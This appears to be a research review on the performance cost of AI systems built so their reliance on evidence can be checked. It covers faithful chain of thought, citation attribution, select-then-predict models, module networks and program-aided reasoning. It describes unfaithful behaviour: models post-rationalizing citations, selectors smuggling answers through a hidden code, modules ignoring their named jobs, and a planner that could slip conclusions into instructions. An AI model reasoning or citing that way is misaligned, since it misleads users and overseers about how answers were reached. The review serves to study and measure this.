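# The Performance Cost of AI Systems Built So That Their Use of Evidence Can Be Checked

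## What does it mean for a system's use of evidence to be checkable by construction?

An AI system is checkable by construction when it is built so that it can reach an answer only through evidence or steps that a person can inspect. One such system writes a short program, runs it and reports only the program's output. Another makes only claims that it can tie to a quoted passage, and a third combines the answers to smaller questions, each worked out separately. All of these designs restrict the model inside them, which may lead to wrong answers, larger bills or questions that the system declines to answer.

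The model inside the system is usually a language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes how probable every possible next token is given the text so far. Training on very large amounts of text leaves a great deal of information in the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, so a language model can answer many questions without being given a document. A reader cannot tell from the answer alone whether it came from the weights or from a document.

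Models often do better when they write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call chain of thought. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give the example of a population in which 30% own at least one television and 24% of those own at least four. The model writes that 24% of 30% is 7.2%, then picks 7.2% from a list of choices. Lanham and colleagues point out that steps written before an answer do not necessarily cause it, and experiments have often found that they don't.

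In retrieval, a search component finds passages relevant to the question and places them in the model's context, the text it reads before answering. The model then often adds citations to its answer. According to *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), trust in these citations rests on the unverified assumption that the cited document causally influenced the sentence that cites it.

Suppose a user gives a system two company reports and asks whether the profit margin rose. The 2024 report gives revenue of 200 and profit of 20, and the 2025 report gives revenue of 250 and profit of 30. The margin rose from 10% (20/200) to 12% (30/250), so the right answer is yes. If the 2025 profit is changed to 22, that year's margin falls to 8.8% and the right answer becomes no. A system that relies on the reports must change its answer too. If it still answers yes, the answer came from somewhere else, perhaps from news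 about the company in its training data or from a hint in the way the user worded the question.

### Support and reliance

A source supports a claim if the claim follows from it, which a reader can check by comparing the two. A system relies on a source if the source helped produce the answer, so that changing the source could change the answer. A reader cannot establish reliance from the source and the claim alone, because it depends on how the system arrived at the claim.

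Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call a source that supports an output a corroborative attribution and a source that caused the output a contributive one. For contributive attribution, they focused on training data. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, extended contributive attribution to documents in the context, which is the sense that matters here.

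Support and reliance can each occur without the other. If a system recalls that the company had a good year, answers yes and cites both reports, the citations support the answer but the system did not rely on them. If it misreads the profit of 30 as 80 and reports a margin of 32%, it relied on a report that does not support the claim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a similar misreading to show why reliance is worth tracing. A search for passages that support the claim finds none, but a search for what caused the claim finds the misread figure.

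Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. They derive tests from this definition. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or reach the same one from different evidence or from memory. The second possibility complicates the margin example a little. If the context also included a press release with the original figures, a system could keep its answer after the edit and still be relying on evidence.

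Wallat and colleagues ran a related test on Command R+, a model that Cohere built for this kind of work. They took short phrases from the model's answers and appended them to passages that otherwise did not support the statement. The model then cited the altered passage in 57% of cases when it was a relevant passage that the model had previously left uncited, and in 12% of cases when it was a random passage. They interpret this as post-rationalization, in which the model generates the answer first and then searches for a passage with matching words.

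A raw rate of this sort needs a control, and in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) used the same context without the planted words. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, four planted words moved the citation in 14.0% and 14.8% of cases on two sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, 9.1% on a third set, and 2.9% on questions about other web text. The control is especially important for passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The citation rate for these was 79% to 90% with the planted words but 100% without them, so the high rate after planting is not evidence that the words attracted citations.

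The gap between 57% and 14% does not measure progress, because the models, the scoring rules and the ways of choosing the planted words all differ. The rates also do not carry over to the strongest models of late 2026, which are far larger. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the planted words are in the doctored passage, a model told to answer from the passages might cite it because it is following that instruction. They did not check cases by hand to see how often this explains the result. Their other finding bears directly on design. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same base model cited no more faithfully than the base model did, in a test that would very probably have caught a shift of seven percentage points. The agents had been rewarded for correct answers, regardless of which passage the answers came from.

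One response is to measure how much an answer relied on its evidence after the system has produced it. The ContextCite method deletes random subsets of sentences from the context, records how probable the original answer remains each time, and fits a linear model whose weights estimate how much each sentence mattered. In one case, 32 such deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. This works on an existing model, but it requires extra runs for every answer and gives only an estimate. A design that is checkable by construction is meant to determine beforehand what evidence an answer can rely on, by limiting what each part of the system can access.

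### The causal condition

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a notation for what the structure has to achieve. Let Z be the question with its instructions, X the visible reasoning or evidence, and Y the answer. In the ideal case, the chain Z→X→Y, the question shapes the reasoning, the reasoning determines the answer, and the question has no direct effect on the answer. The paper also describes three other structures. Under a common cause, the question produces the reasoning and the answer independently, so the reasoning doesn't affect the answer. Under full connection, the answer depends on both the question and the reasoning. Under isolation, neither the instructions nor the reasoning affects the answer, which *Correlation or Causation* (2025) attributes to memorised pairs of questions and answers.

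Interventions can distinguish these causal structures. If corrupting the reasoning while holding the question fixed doesn't change the answer, the link X→Y is missing. If adding a misleading hint to the instructions while holding the reasoning fixed does change the answer, there is a shortcut. On school word problems, corrupted reasoning cut the accuracy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of that period, from 74.2% to 1.8%, while a misleading hint had no effect, as a chain predicts. On the addition of long numbers, corrupted reasoning barely affected the same model's accuracy, but the hint cut it from 78.2% to 22.8%. With ordinary chain of thought, then, the causal structure has to be found by testing a particular model on a particular task.

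Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, state the condition as an equation. An ordinary model draws its answer from p(y | z, x), a distribution that may depend on the question as well as on the reasoning. In a faithful process,

p(y | z, x) = p(y | x),

so that once the reasoning is fixed, the question makes no further difference. The question still influences the answer, but only by way of the reasoning.

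Wang and colleagues try to enforce this inside a single model. A language model computes each new token using attention, a mechanism that draws on the tokens before it. Their method sets the attention from answer tokens to question tokens to zero. This mask removes the direct path from question to answer, but it guarantees less than the equation requires. The model could see the question while it was writing its reasoning, so the internal states it computed at each reasoning token may still carry information about the question that never appears in the text. The answer depends on these hidden states, but a reader sees only the text. The stricter alternative is to delete the question and have the model start afresh from the written reasoning. They tried this and got worse accuracy, possibly because the model had been relying partly on the hidden states.

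Strict separation also creates a practical problem, because a component that receives only the numbers 200, 20, 250 and 30 has no information about whether the user asked about margins or growth. Either X must include the operation, such as 30/250 > 20/200, or part of the question must pass through by an agreed route. Wang and colleagues leave the answer options visible on multiple-choice tasks for this reason.

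Even a perfect chain does not restrict what X contains. If X is just the word "yes", the answer depends on X alone and the equation holds, but the reader has nothing to inspect. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained under the strict condition from the start may learn to write reasoning that merely reveals the answer.

### The selector loophole

The same failure can go unnoticed in select-then-predict models, which appear to meet the condition. One network, the selector, reads the whole input and picks a snippet. A second, the predictor, receives only the snippet and gives the answer. Lei and colleagues proposed this design for text in 2016, training the two networks together. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) repeats the usual claim that the selected words must be responsible for the prediction because the predictor receives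 nothing else.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample. Any opaque classifier that judges whether a film review is positive can be placed inside a selector. The selector runs the classifier on the full review, then passes the predictor the first word if the verdict is positive and the first two words if it is negative. The predictor only has to count the words to match the classifier's accuracy. Every prediction passes through the snippet, but the snippet explains nothing. A subtler selector could pass on the three most positive or three most negative words, depending on the verdict, and a human reader would find them quite convincing.

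The code can arise in training without anyone designing it. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained an existing method of this type, L2X, to recognise handwritten digits from a single selected pixel, and it reached 96% accuracy. One pixel's brightness cannot distinguish ten digits that well, but the selector can use the pixel's position to signal the digit, since it has hundreds of positions to choose from and needs only ten signals. The training objective itself favours such a code. They prove that if the input determines the label, and there are at least as many input features as labels, then joint training with a penalty on the size of the selection is at its optimum when the selector picks at most one feature.

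The margin example shows why the loophole is easy to miss. Suppose a selector reads both reports, works out the answer, and passes on the profit lines in chronological order for yes and in reverse order for no. The predictor gets its answer from the order. If the 2025 profit in the report is changed to 22, the selector works out the new answer and reverses the lines, so the system correctly switches to no and passes the test for reliance on the reports. To expose the code, someone has to edit the figures in the snippet after the selector has finished and see whether the predictor responds to them.

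Jethani and colleagues prove a related result about omissions. For example, if a footnote in the 2025 report determines which of two profit figures applies, a selector can use the footnote to choose the figure and then leave the footnote out. The reader sees the correct figure but not why it was chosen.

Researchers have proposed several repairs. In the pipeline models of *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for such systems, the selector and the predictor train separately and share no parameters, so they cannot develop a shared code. Jethani and colleagues test selections with an independent predictor trained on random subsets of the input, which contain no code to learn. Neither repair stops a selector from choosing one-sided evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg, whose proposal *This Reads Like That* (2023) summarises, would predict from the full text first, then build up a snippet until it suffices for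 the same prediction. This gives up the bottleneck, since the answer no longer passes through the snippet. Zheng and colleagues reject this approach and hold that people must be able to understand the selection step itself. Their own tests suggest that this is hard. Replacing one word with a near-synonym changed the selected words in 23% of cases for one model and 34% for another, and graduate students asked to match selections to sentences got 45 of 80 right, about what guessing would give. These were small sentiment classifiers, but the argument for the bottleneck has the same gap at any model size, because the step that chooses the evidence sees the full text and the bottleneck does not check that step.

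### Measuring what a design costs

The performance cost of a design is how much worse the constrained system performs than a stated unconstrained baseline. This can mean lower accuracy with the same computation, or more computation to reach the same accuracy. A design can also take more time and money. For example, the single-model method of Wang and colleagues ran about three times as fast as a rival that splits reasoning and answering between two models. Some tasks do not fit a design. A program can compare two margins, for instance, but is little help in judging whether a chief executive's letter sounds evasive.

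Accuracy figures often leave out questions that a model declines to answer. Khan and Bhuyan told their models to answer only from five retrieved passages, with exactly one citation per sentence. Of the base model's responses to 499 questions, 149 were statements that it did not know the answer, 35 broke the citation rule, and 315 (63%) were answers in the required form. It is unclear how much of the shortfall these rules caused, because some of the passages surely lacked the answer and the models were not also run without the rules for comparison.

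In principle, we should expect some loss of accuracy. Tran and Kiela (2026) explain why in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, for systems whose parts pass messages to each other. Let C be the full context and M a message computed from it. Anyone who holds C can compute M and then apply any method that answers from M, so the lowest achievable error from C is never higher than the lowest achievable error from M. Computing M can discard information about the answer but cannot add any. For example, if one stage of the margin system passes on only whole percentages, a rise from 10% to 10.2% is lost.

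The argument assumes an ideal reader of C, but real models make poor use of long or cluttered contexts, so a step that filters the context may help more than it harms. Tran and Kiela compared a single model with a sequential pipeline at equal budgets of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the single model scored 39.0% and the pipeline 37.6% at 500 tokens. But at 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the pipeline scored 36.4% and the single model 29.0%.

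Researchers must also choose which resource to hold equal. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, lists six: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, delay, the number of independent attempts, and calls to outside tools. His audit of nine studies of multi-agent systems covers 123 comparisons in which the multi-agent system beat a single run of one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared or reversed once the single model could also make several attempts. In one study, a single run averaged 67.0%, a debate among five copies of the model 71.5%, and a majority vote over five independent answers 74.7%, so debate gained 4.5 points over the single run but fell about three points short of the vote. The audit's rule for gains can be reversed to assess accuracy losses. A loss counts against a design only if the baseline used no more of the chosen resource than the design did, and a claim that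 the design loses no accuracy requires a baseline that used at least as much.

A prompted cost is the performance lost when an existing model is only told to follow a design, and a trained cost is the loss that remains after training for it. *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) measured a prompted cost by having OpenAI's GPT-4o compose each sentence through a small program that records its sources. On one dataset, the score for correct answers was 41.0, against 44.0 when the same model was simply told to cite, while the share of sentences without a citation fell from 25.8% to zero. Because the baseline also cited sources, the difference in scores excludes any loss from citing itself. Some prompted costs have little to do with evidence. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that most of the accuracy loss in open-weight models came from just requesting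 a structured format such as JSON, before any software enforced it. Most recent closed models showed little or no loss.

Wang and colleagues' results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, show how much the estimated performance cost can depend on the baseline. Their method, which combines training with the attention mask, scored 86.8% with the open model Llama-3.1-8B.

| Baseline | Baseline accuracy | Result for the trained and masked model |
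|---|---|---|
| Same model, untouched | 86.2% | gains 0.6 points |
| Same model, trained but not masked | 88.8% | loses 2.0 points |
| Best untouched model in the study (Qwen3-8B) | 91.8% | loses 5.0 points |

The comparison with the untouched model mixes the effect of the mask with the benefit of extra training on examples from a stronger model. Only the comparison with the trained model without the mask isolates the mask's effect. Putting the mask on the untouched model gave 84.4%, a loss of 1.8 points, which is the closest this study comes to measuring the loss from prompting a model to follow the constraint. With 500 test questions, two points amount to ten questions, and on the easier version of the test the trained model's loss shrank to a single question, so the study shows a small loss at most. The comparison with the best model matters to someone deciding what to deploy, and it comes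 closest to what AI safety researchers call the alignment tax, the extra cost of a safer system over the most capable alternative. It is also the hardest baseline for studies of these designs to supply, because it changes with every new release.

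## What does it cost to assemble an answer from separate modules?

A modular program splits the work between a planner and a set of modules. The planner turns the question into a layout, which specifies which modules to run and where each one gets its inputs. Each module has one narrow job, such as finding the dogs in a photograph or merging two sentences, and receives only those inputs. A reader can inspect the layout and every intermediate output, but these explain the answer only if each module does the job it is named for.

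### Neural module networks

In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) built such a system for questions about images. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module marks the red shapes and another marks the circles. A third shifts the circle marks upwards to cover the area above each circle. A combining module keeps only the places where the two sets of marks overlap, and a final module checks whether anything is left.

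On an artificial test with coloured shapes, this system scored 90.6% and a conventional network 65.3%. On VQA, a large set of questions about photographs, the modules alone scored only 42.7%, less than the 48.8% of a network given only the question. Andreas and colleagues therefore averaged the modules' prediction with that of a second network that processed the question directly. The combination scored 54.8%, about one point more than an end-to-end model, a single network that goes straight from image and question to answer. But the second network can answer that a bear is brown without using the picture, so it lets the system bypass the evidence. Removing it lowers the score by 12.1 points.

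The layouts in this system came from a grammatical parser. *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016) trained a layout predictor together with the modules, and *Learning to Reason* (2017) used a trained planner that produced expressions such as count(relocate(find())). A module's name may not describe what it does. Andreas and colleagues call their module names "a notational convenience", because the modules are trained only on whether the final answer is right, and nothing forces the cat module to detect cats.

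### Modules that did not do their jobs

In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether modules trained this way did what their names implied. In their main task, NLVR2, the system sees two photographs and judges whether a sentence describes them correctly. For "All the dogs are black", the layout counts the dogs, counts the black dogs, and compares the two numbers. The researchers supplied correct layouts, so any failure had to come from the modules. For 536 examples, annotators drew the boxes each module should have picked out. The faithfulness score, an F1 score, is high only if a module finds most of the right boxes and few wrong ones.

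The network scored 71.2% on the task, nearly matching the 71.7% scored by LXMERT, the end-to-end model it was built on. Its faithfulness score was 0.11. The highest attainable score was 0.89 because the object detector never proposed some of the correct boxes. The network mostly did not carry out the sensible plan shown in its layout, so the layout would have misled a reader who trusted it.

The counting module was part of the problem. It received visual features of the image as well as the earlier modules' outputs, so it could learn to find and filter the objects itself. The word representations also carried information from elsewhere in the sentence. In one case, the module meant to find llamas selected none of them, presumably because its input also included information about the word "eating" and no llama was eating. As with the selector and predictor in the previous section, joint training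 had let the modules divide the work in a way that didn't match their labels.

Subramanian and colleagues replaced the counter with one that receives only the boxes and their probabilities, blanked out the words that a module was not supposed to use, and pretrained the finding and filtering modules on other images with labelled boxes. Faithfulness rose to 0.47 and accuracy fell to 68.7%, which is 2.5 points below the original module network and 3.0 below LXMERT. The pretraining did not reduce accuracy, so the loss came from removing information that the modules had been using. Since 0.47 is only about half of the attainable score, this experiment doesn't show how much accuracy a fully faithful network would lose.

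They tested two interventions on DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. Supervising the intermediate outputs of some modules made the network more faithful and raised its answer score slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. In a different setup, they removed a module that provided a shortcut by answering straight from the passage, and the score fell from 63.5 to 60.8.

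More faithful modules sometimes also generalised better. On DROP, supervising the modules raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3 when the training questions involved maximums and the test questions involved minimums. On NLVR2, however, the least faithful network tended to generalise best.

### Visual programs and their end-to-end rivals

Large language models made it possible to stop training the modules together. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) describes VisProg, in which GPT-3 writes a short program from the question and a few examples, and existing vision models carry it out. To determine whether a small truck is to the left or right of some people in helmets, the program locates the people, crops the image on one side of them, and uses a question-answering model to check whether the crop contains a small truck. Because GPT-3 never receives the image, it cannot work out the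 answer from the picture and hide it in the program, which closes the selector loophole at the planning stage.

Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, had OpenAI's Codex model write ordinary Python programs. To work out how many muffins each child should get, one program finds eight muffins and two children in an image, then divides. They write that their approach "guarantees faithfulness by construction". The guarantee covers how results pass from one step to the next, but not where a module gets its output. When asked about the competition between two skyscrapers in a photograph, the program has a vision model name the buildings and then asks GPT-3 about them. Every line of the program runs as written, but most of the answer comes from what GPT-3 learned in training.

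These programs also contain a model that could have answered the question alone. Comparing the whole program with that model isolates fairly well how much the structure helps or hurts performance. The table makes this comparison for GQA, a set of questions about photographs that usually take several steps to answer.

| Study | Question-answering module | Program | Same module alone | Difference |
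|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kembhavi, subset of GQA | ViLT | 50.5% | 47.8% | +2.7 |
| Surís and colleagues | BLIP-2 | 48.1% | 44.7% | +3.4 |
| Wan, Wu and colleagues, before training | InternVL1.5-2B | 56.3% | 63.2% | −6.9 |
| Wan, Wu and colleagues, after training | InternVL1.5-2B | 58.0% | 64.6% | −6.6 |

The early gains are smaller than they look. VisProg's 50.5% came from a vote over five runs, and a single run with randomly chosen examples scored 48.2%, 0.4 points above ViLT. ViperGPT's designers had chosen a different set of modules for each task. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun, 2023) tested it with the full set every time, and its average score on two benchmarks went from 8.7 points above BLIP-2 to 0.8 points below. With BLIP-2 as the only module, the system kept 95% of its performance on questions with free-form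 answers. Programs also crashed in 1% to 3% of cases on those questions and in 12% to 18% on multiple-choice ones.

Both systems were also far behind models trained for the task. The best of these scored 72.1% on GQA, 24 points above ViperGPT. VisProg's program extended a model that accepts only one image at a time to statements about pairs of images, but it scored 62.4%, compared with 76.3% for a fine-tuned end-to-end model.

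The sign reverses in the last two rows, which come from *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), probably because InternVL can handle most GQA questions whole, so splitting them mainly adds chances for error. Better parts did not help by themselves, as the untrained program scored 56.2% with a newer detector and the newer InternVL3-2B. The planner was also no longer the main problem. Faulty programs had caused errors in 16% of the GQA cases that VisProg's designers inspected, but Wan, Wu and colleagues found very few faulty programs and traced most errors to the vision models.

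A program can lose accuracy because it normally keeps only the top answer from each module. Suppose it must decide whether at least one of two objects, a laptop and a chair, is plastic, and the vision model gives each a 0.4 probability of being plastic. The program records "no" twice and answers no. If the two judgements are independent, the probability that at least one object is plastic is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the better answer is yes.

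These hard choices also block training, because an error in the final answer cannot be traced back through them by the usual methods. Wan, Wu and colleagues therefore train on the full probabilities. For a sub-question about part of an image, the probability of answer a is

P(a) = Σₖ P(a | crop k) · P(crop k),

where the sum runs over all the places where the detector thinks the object might be. The final answer's probability then follows from rules like the one for "either" above, and training can adjust every model involved. When they ran the trained program, it went back to making hard choices.

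On GQA, the modular program scored 6.9 points below the end-to-end model with prompting, and the gap was almost the same, 6.6 points, when both were trained. Another table in the paper gives the trained program 58.9%, which would narrow the gap to 5.7 points. After training on GQA, the program did better than the end-to-end model on questions about a different image collection, Open Images (44.7% versus 42.7%). This may be because cropped images from the two collections resemble each other more than full images do, so what the modules had learned still applied.

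This method also trains modules on final answers alone, which led the modules of Subramanian and colleagues to stray from their intended jobs. Starting from capable vision models and one-step programs should reduce that risk. But Wan, Wu and colleagues checked their modules by sorting wrong answers by cause, which would miss a module that does the wrong job and still gets the right answer. Their models are also tiny by the standards of late 2026, so the six or seven points may not hold for the strongest current systems.

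### One model with tools

Many newer vision-language models use tool calls instead of a program. A single model sees the whole image, reasons in text, and can optionally crop or enlarge a region. This avoids the losses of a fixed layout but also removes the bottleneck, because regardless of what the crop contains, the model can answer from the original image or a guess.

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the crops were relevant. For each question that a model answered correctly on V*, a test that requires finding small objects in large photographs, GPT-4o judged whether any crop showed the object in question. At least one crop did in 57% of cases for the model DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner. A reader could not have used the crops to confirm the remaining correct answers.

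They then trained a model, CodeV, with a reward for useful crops on top of the reward for correct answers. A judge assigned the crop reward based on the question and the tool's output, without seeing the model's reasoning. CodeV produced relevant crops at roughly 1.3 to 2 times the rate of other tool-using models. Its accuracy averaged 69.7% on tests of perception, compared with 67.5% for the same starting model trained only for correct answers. However, the reward and the evaluation measure nearly the same thing, and both test whether a crop could support an answer rather than whether the model relied on it.

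Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, restore some of the separation between modules. A second copy of the model receives only the question and the crop, and returns a verdict on whether the crop helps, with a reason. If the crop does not help, the system discards it and passes on only the verdict, though the main model can still answer from the original photograph. The trained system matched or beat earlier models on accuracy while using fewer tokens. The verdicts need training to be reliable. When a much larger model supplied them to DeepEyes without retraining, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 86.2% on V* but fell from 70.4% to 68.1% on another test with very large images.

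### Building text from source sentences

GenerationPrograms, by Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, applies the modular idea to written answers. The planner, GPT-4o, reads the question and numbered sentences from the retrieved documents, then writes a small program for each sentence of the answer. Each program is a tree whose leaves are source sentences and whose other nodes are operations that paraphrase a sentence, compress it, fuse several into one, or extract one unchanged. The root outputs the finished sentence, and the leaves are its citations.

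Suppose sentence A of the 2024 report is "Revenue was 200 and profit was 20." Sentence B of the 2025 report is "Despite a slow spring, the company made a profit of 30 on revenue of 250." The planner might write

`fusion(A, compression(B), instruction="Compare the two years")`

The compression module receives only sentence B and shortens it to "Profit was 30 on revenue of 250." The fusion module receives sentence A, the shortened sentence and the instruction. If the sentences it receives include their dates, it might return "Profit was 20 on revenue of 200 in 2024, and 30 on revenue of 250 in 2025". The system automatically cites A and B.

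This still does not show whether the margin rose, because no module does division. Wan and colleagues exclude complex reasoning and questions that require chaining several facts from their system's scope. A fusion module could do the calculation, since it is also a language model, but the reader would not see the working.

The system was compared with prompts from ALCE, a benchmark for cited answers, which tell the model to cite documents as it writes. ASQA consists of factual questions, and its exact-match score checks for the expected short answers. LFQA asks for longer explanations. For these and for news summaries, ROUGE-L measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference text. Attribution F1 automatically scores whether the cited documents support the sentences and whether each citation is warranted. All figures are for citations to whole documents.

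| Task | Method | Answer score | Attribution F1 | Sentences without citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (exact match) | ALCE prompting | 44.0 | 62.7 | 25.8% |
| ASQA (exact match) | GenerationPrograms | 41.0 | 87.1 | 0% |
| LFQA (ROUGE-L) | ALCE prompting | 39.4 | 55.4 | 40.0% |
| LFQA (ROUGE-L) | GenerationPrograms | 32.3 | 94.4 | 0% |
| News summaries (ROUGE-L) | ALCE prompting | 19.5 | 63.8 | 25.4% |
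| News summaries (ROUGE-L) | GenerationPrograms | 19.3 | 94.4 | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because every sentence must have leaves. The 7.1-point loss on LFQA is probably an artefact of the measure. ALCE's prompt includes a sample answer whose style the model can copy, while the example for GenerationPrograms is a program, and its answers are longer and worded differently. When a language model judged correctness instead, ALCE scored 87.5 and GenerationPrograms 86.7, a difference well within chance. Two human raters compared 25 pairs of answers with the references and preferred GenerationPrograms, by 4.3 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. The dataset has only 45 questions, so this is weak evidence for a gain, but it is evidence against a large loss.

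The loss on ASQA is harder to dismiss, because extra words should not stop a short answer from matching and the additional evaluations covered only LFQA. The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. When the ALCE prompts required citations to individual sentences, which GenerationPrograms supplies anyway, the baseline fell to 42.3 and the gap to 1.3 points. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, however, the document-level gap was 5.7 points. All these losses were measured with prompting, and the loss after training is unknown.

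GenerationPrograms is also slower. An answer on LFQA took 12.7 seconds, compared with 3.7 for ALCE prompting. Correcting mistakes adds less time, however, because only the faulty modules need to run again. With a round of checking and repair, GenerationPrograms took 14.5 seconds and ALCE took 30.0, since ALCE had to produce five complete answers and pick the best.

Wan and colleagues also used the method in reverse, asking GPT-4o for a program that would reproduce an existing human-written answer. Measured against the sentences annotators had marked, the sentences it chose had an F1 of 47.4, compared with 7.8 when the model was simply asked for sources. This attribution is post hoc, so the program describes one way the answer could have been written, which may not be how its writer produced it.

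### What the tree leaves unchecked

A tree records which sentences went into a module, but not whether the output follows from them. On LFQA, 95.5% of module outputs passed an automatic check for this, compared with 85.8% on ASQA. Resampling the failures raised these figures to 97.2% and 87.7%. The rates are approximate, because the system's automatic attribution judge agreed with human readers on only 78.1% of a small sample. In a nested tree, a mistake near the leaves can carry through to the finished sentence.

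Unlike VisProg's planner, this one has read all the evidence, and it sends the modules free text, so its instructions can also supply a conclusion that should come from the cited sentences. In the margin example, it could write "Merge these sentences to say that the margin rose". If someone then changed the 2025 profit to 22 and reran the same program, the fusion module might follow the instruction and still report a rise. A reader can at least see the instruction, and rerunning the modules on edited sentences would expose the problem. Hiding the documents from the planner would prevent it, but then the planner could not choose sentences from them.

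Neither remedy explains why the planner chose those sentences. In one example from Wan and colleagues, the question is whether public schools should teach religion. The ALCE answer gives benefits and then US Supreme Court rulings that public schools must remain secular, though it attaches twenty citations to a single sentence. The GenerationPrograms answer has four sentences, each with one or two citations, and all four are about benefits. The rulings were in the sources, but no tree used them, and a reader who checked every citation would not learn about them.

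## What does it cost to let code, solvers and proof checkers produce the answer?

Unlike GenerationPrograms, an ordinary computer program can divide and compare, so it can work out whether the company's margin rose. If a language model writes such a program and an interpreter (the software that runs code) produces the answer, a reader can trace the answer back through the lines of code that led to it.

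Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the work into two stages. In the translation stage, a language model turns the question into a chain of small steps, each with a comment in English and some code. In the problem-solving stage, a deterministic solver, which always returns the same result for the same code, runs the chain, and its output is the answer. The solver may be a Python interpreter, a planning program or a logic engine, depending on the task. For the margin question, the model might write:

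```
# 1. What was the margin in 2024? (support: "revenue of 200, profit of 20")
margin_2024 = 20 / 200
# 2. What was the margin in 2025? (support: "revenue of 250, profit of 30")
margin_2025 = 30 / 250
# 3. Did the margin rise? (depends on 1 and 2)
print("yes" if margin_2025 > margin_2024 else "no")
```

This prints "yes". A reader can check the four figures against the reports and the last line against the question. Replacing 30 with 22 changes the output to "no". The model and the interpreter also cannot develop a private code, as a jointly trained selector and predictor can, because training the model doesn't change what Python statements mean.

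However, the model could instead write:

```
print("yes")
```

The formal guarantee holds, but the program contains nothing to inspect, as with written reasoning that consists only of the word "yes". Anyone who opens the program will notice this. The error is harder to spot in a program that compares the two profits instead of the two margins. That program prints "yes" whether the 2025 profit is 30 or 22, since both exceed the earlier profit of 20, and its comment could still read "Did the margin rise?" Lyu and colleagues did not force the comments to match the code. On three of the four datasets where they removed the comments, accuracy barely changed.

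The guarantee therefore covers only what happens after the program is written, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the translation stage "is still opaque". As with ViperGPT's question about skyscrapers, it also doesn't cover facts that come from a model's memory, such as the density of a pear in a program that decides whether a pear would sink in water.

### Early gains over chain of thought

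Lyu and colleagues tested the design on ten datasets with OpenAI's Codex and compared it with chain of thought from the same model. The design scored higher on nine of the ten. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 72.1%. On CLUTRR, which asks how two people in a short story are related, it rose from 40.8% to 58.9%.

Other groups had similar ideas at about the same time. PAL (Gao et al., late 2022) also has a model write Python for an interpreter to run, and it scored 72.0% on GSM8K with the same version of Codex. Logic-LM (Pan et al., 2023) has a model translate logic problems into one of several formal languages and returns the solver's error messages to the model so it can correct its translation.

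The one loss was on StrategyQA, which has questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The two-stage design scored 63.0%, compared with 73.2% for chain of thought and 67.1% for Codex answering without reasoning. Lyu and colleagues found syntax errors in 29% of the programs for questions that only chain of thought got right, probably because Codex had seen little Datalog, the logic language these programs used. A solver also cannot recall the right facts, which is the harder part of such questions.

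Most of the gain on arithmetic came from having the interpreter do the calculation. When Codex had to state the answer itself after writing the program, its accuracy on GSM8K fell by 50.8 points. This suggests that the interpreter determined most of the answers, because a model that cannot work out what its program will print cannot write the correct answer into the program as a constant. A model that can do the arithmetic itself could do so.

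The gain also depends on how many attempts each method makes. When both methods took a majority vote over 40 attempts, the gain on GSM8K shrank from 9.0 points to 1.8 (79.8% against 78.0%), but on CLUTRR it grew from 18.1 to 26.2.

### When programs help and when they hurt

Stronger models make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so they gain less from an interpreter. In *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, He and Wang (2025) used GPT-4o to compare chain of thought with programs in Python or Prolog, a language for stating logical rules. Some prompts included one worked example in a declarative style, which states the conditions a solution must meet and leaves the search to the solver.

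| Task | Example in program prompt | Chain of thought | Prolog | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | no | 94.6% | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| GSM-Hard (the same with large numbers) | no | 69.1% | 71.3% | 75.7% |
| GSM-Hard | yes | 69.1% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | no | 28.2% | 28.9% | 38.1% |
| ZebraLogic | yes | 28.2% | 58.8% | 71.7% |
| EntailmentBank (deductions from science facts) | no | 81.8% | 27.4% | not tested |

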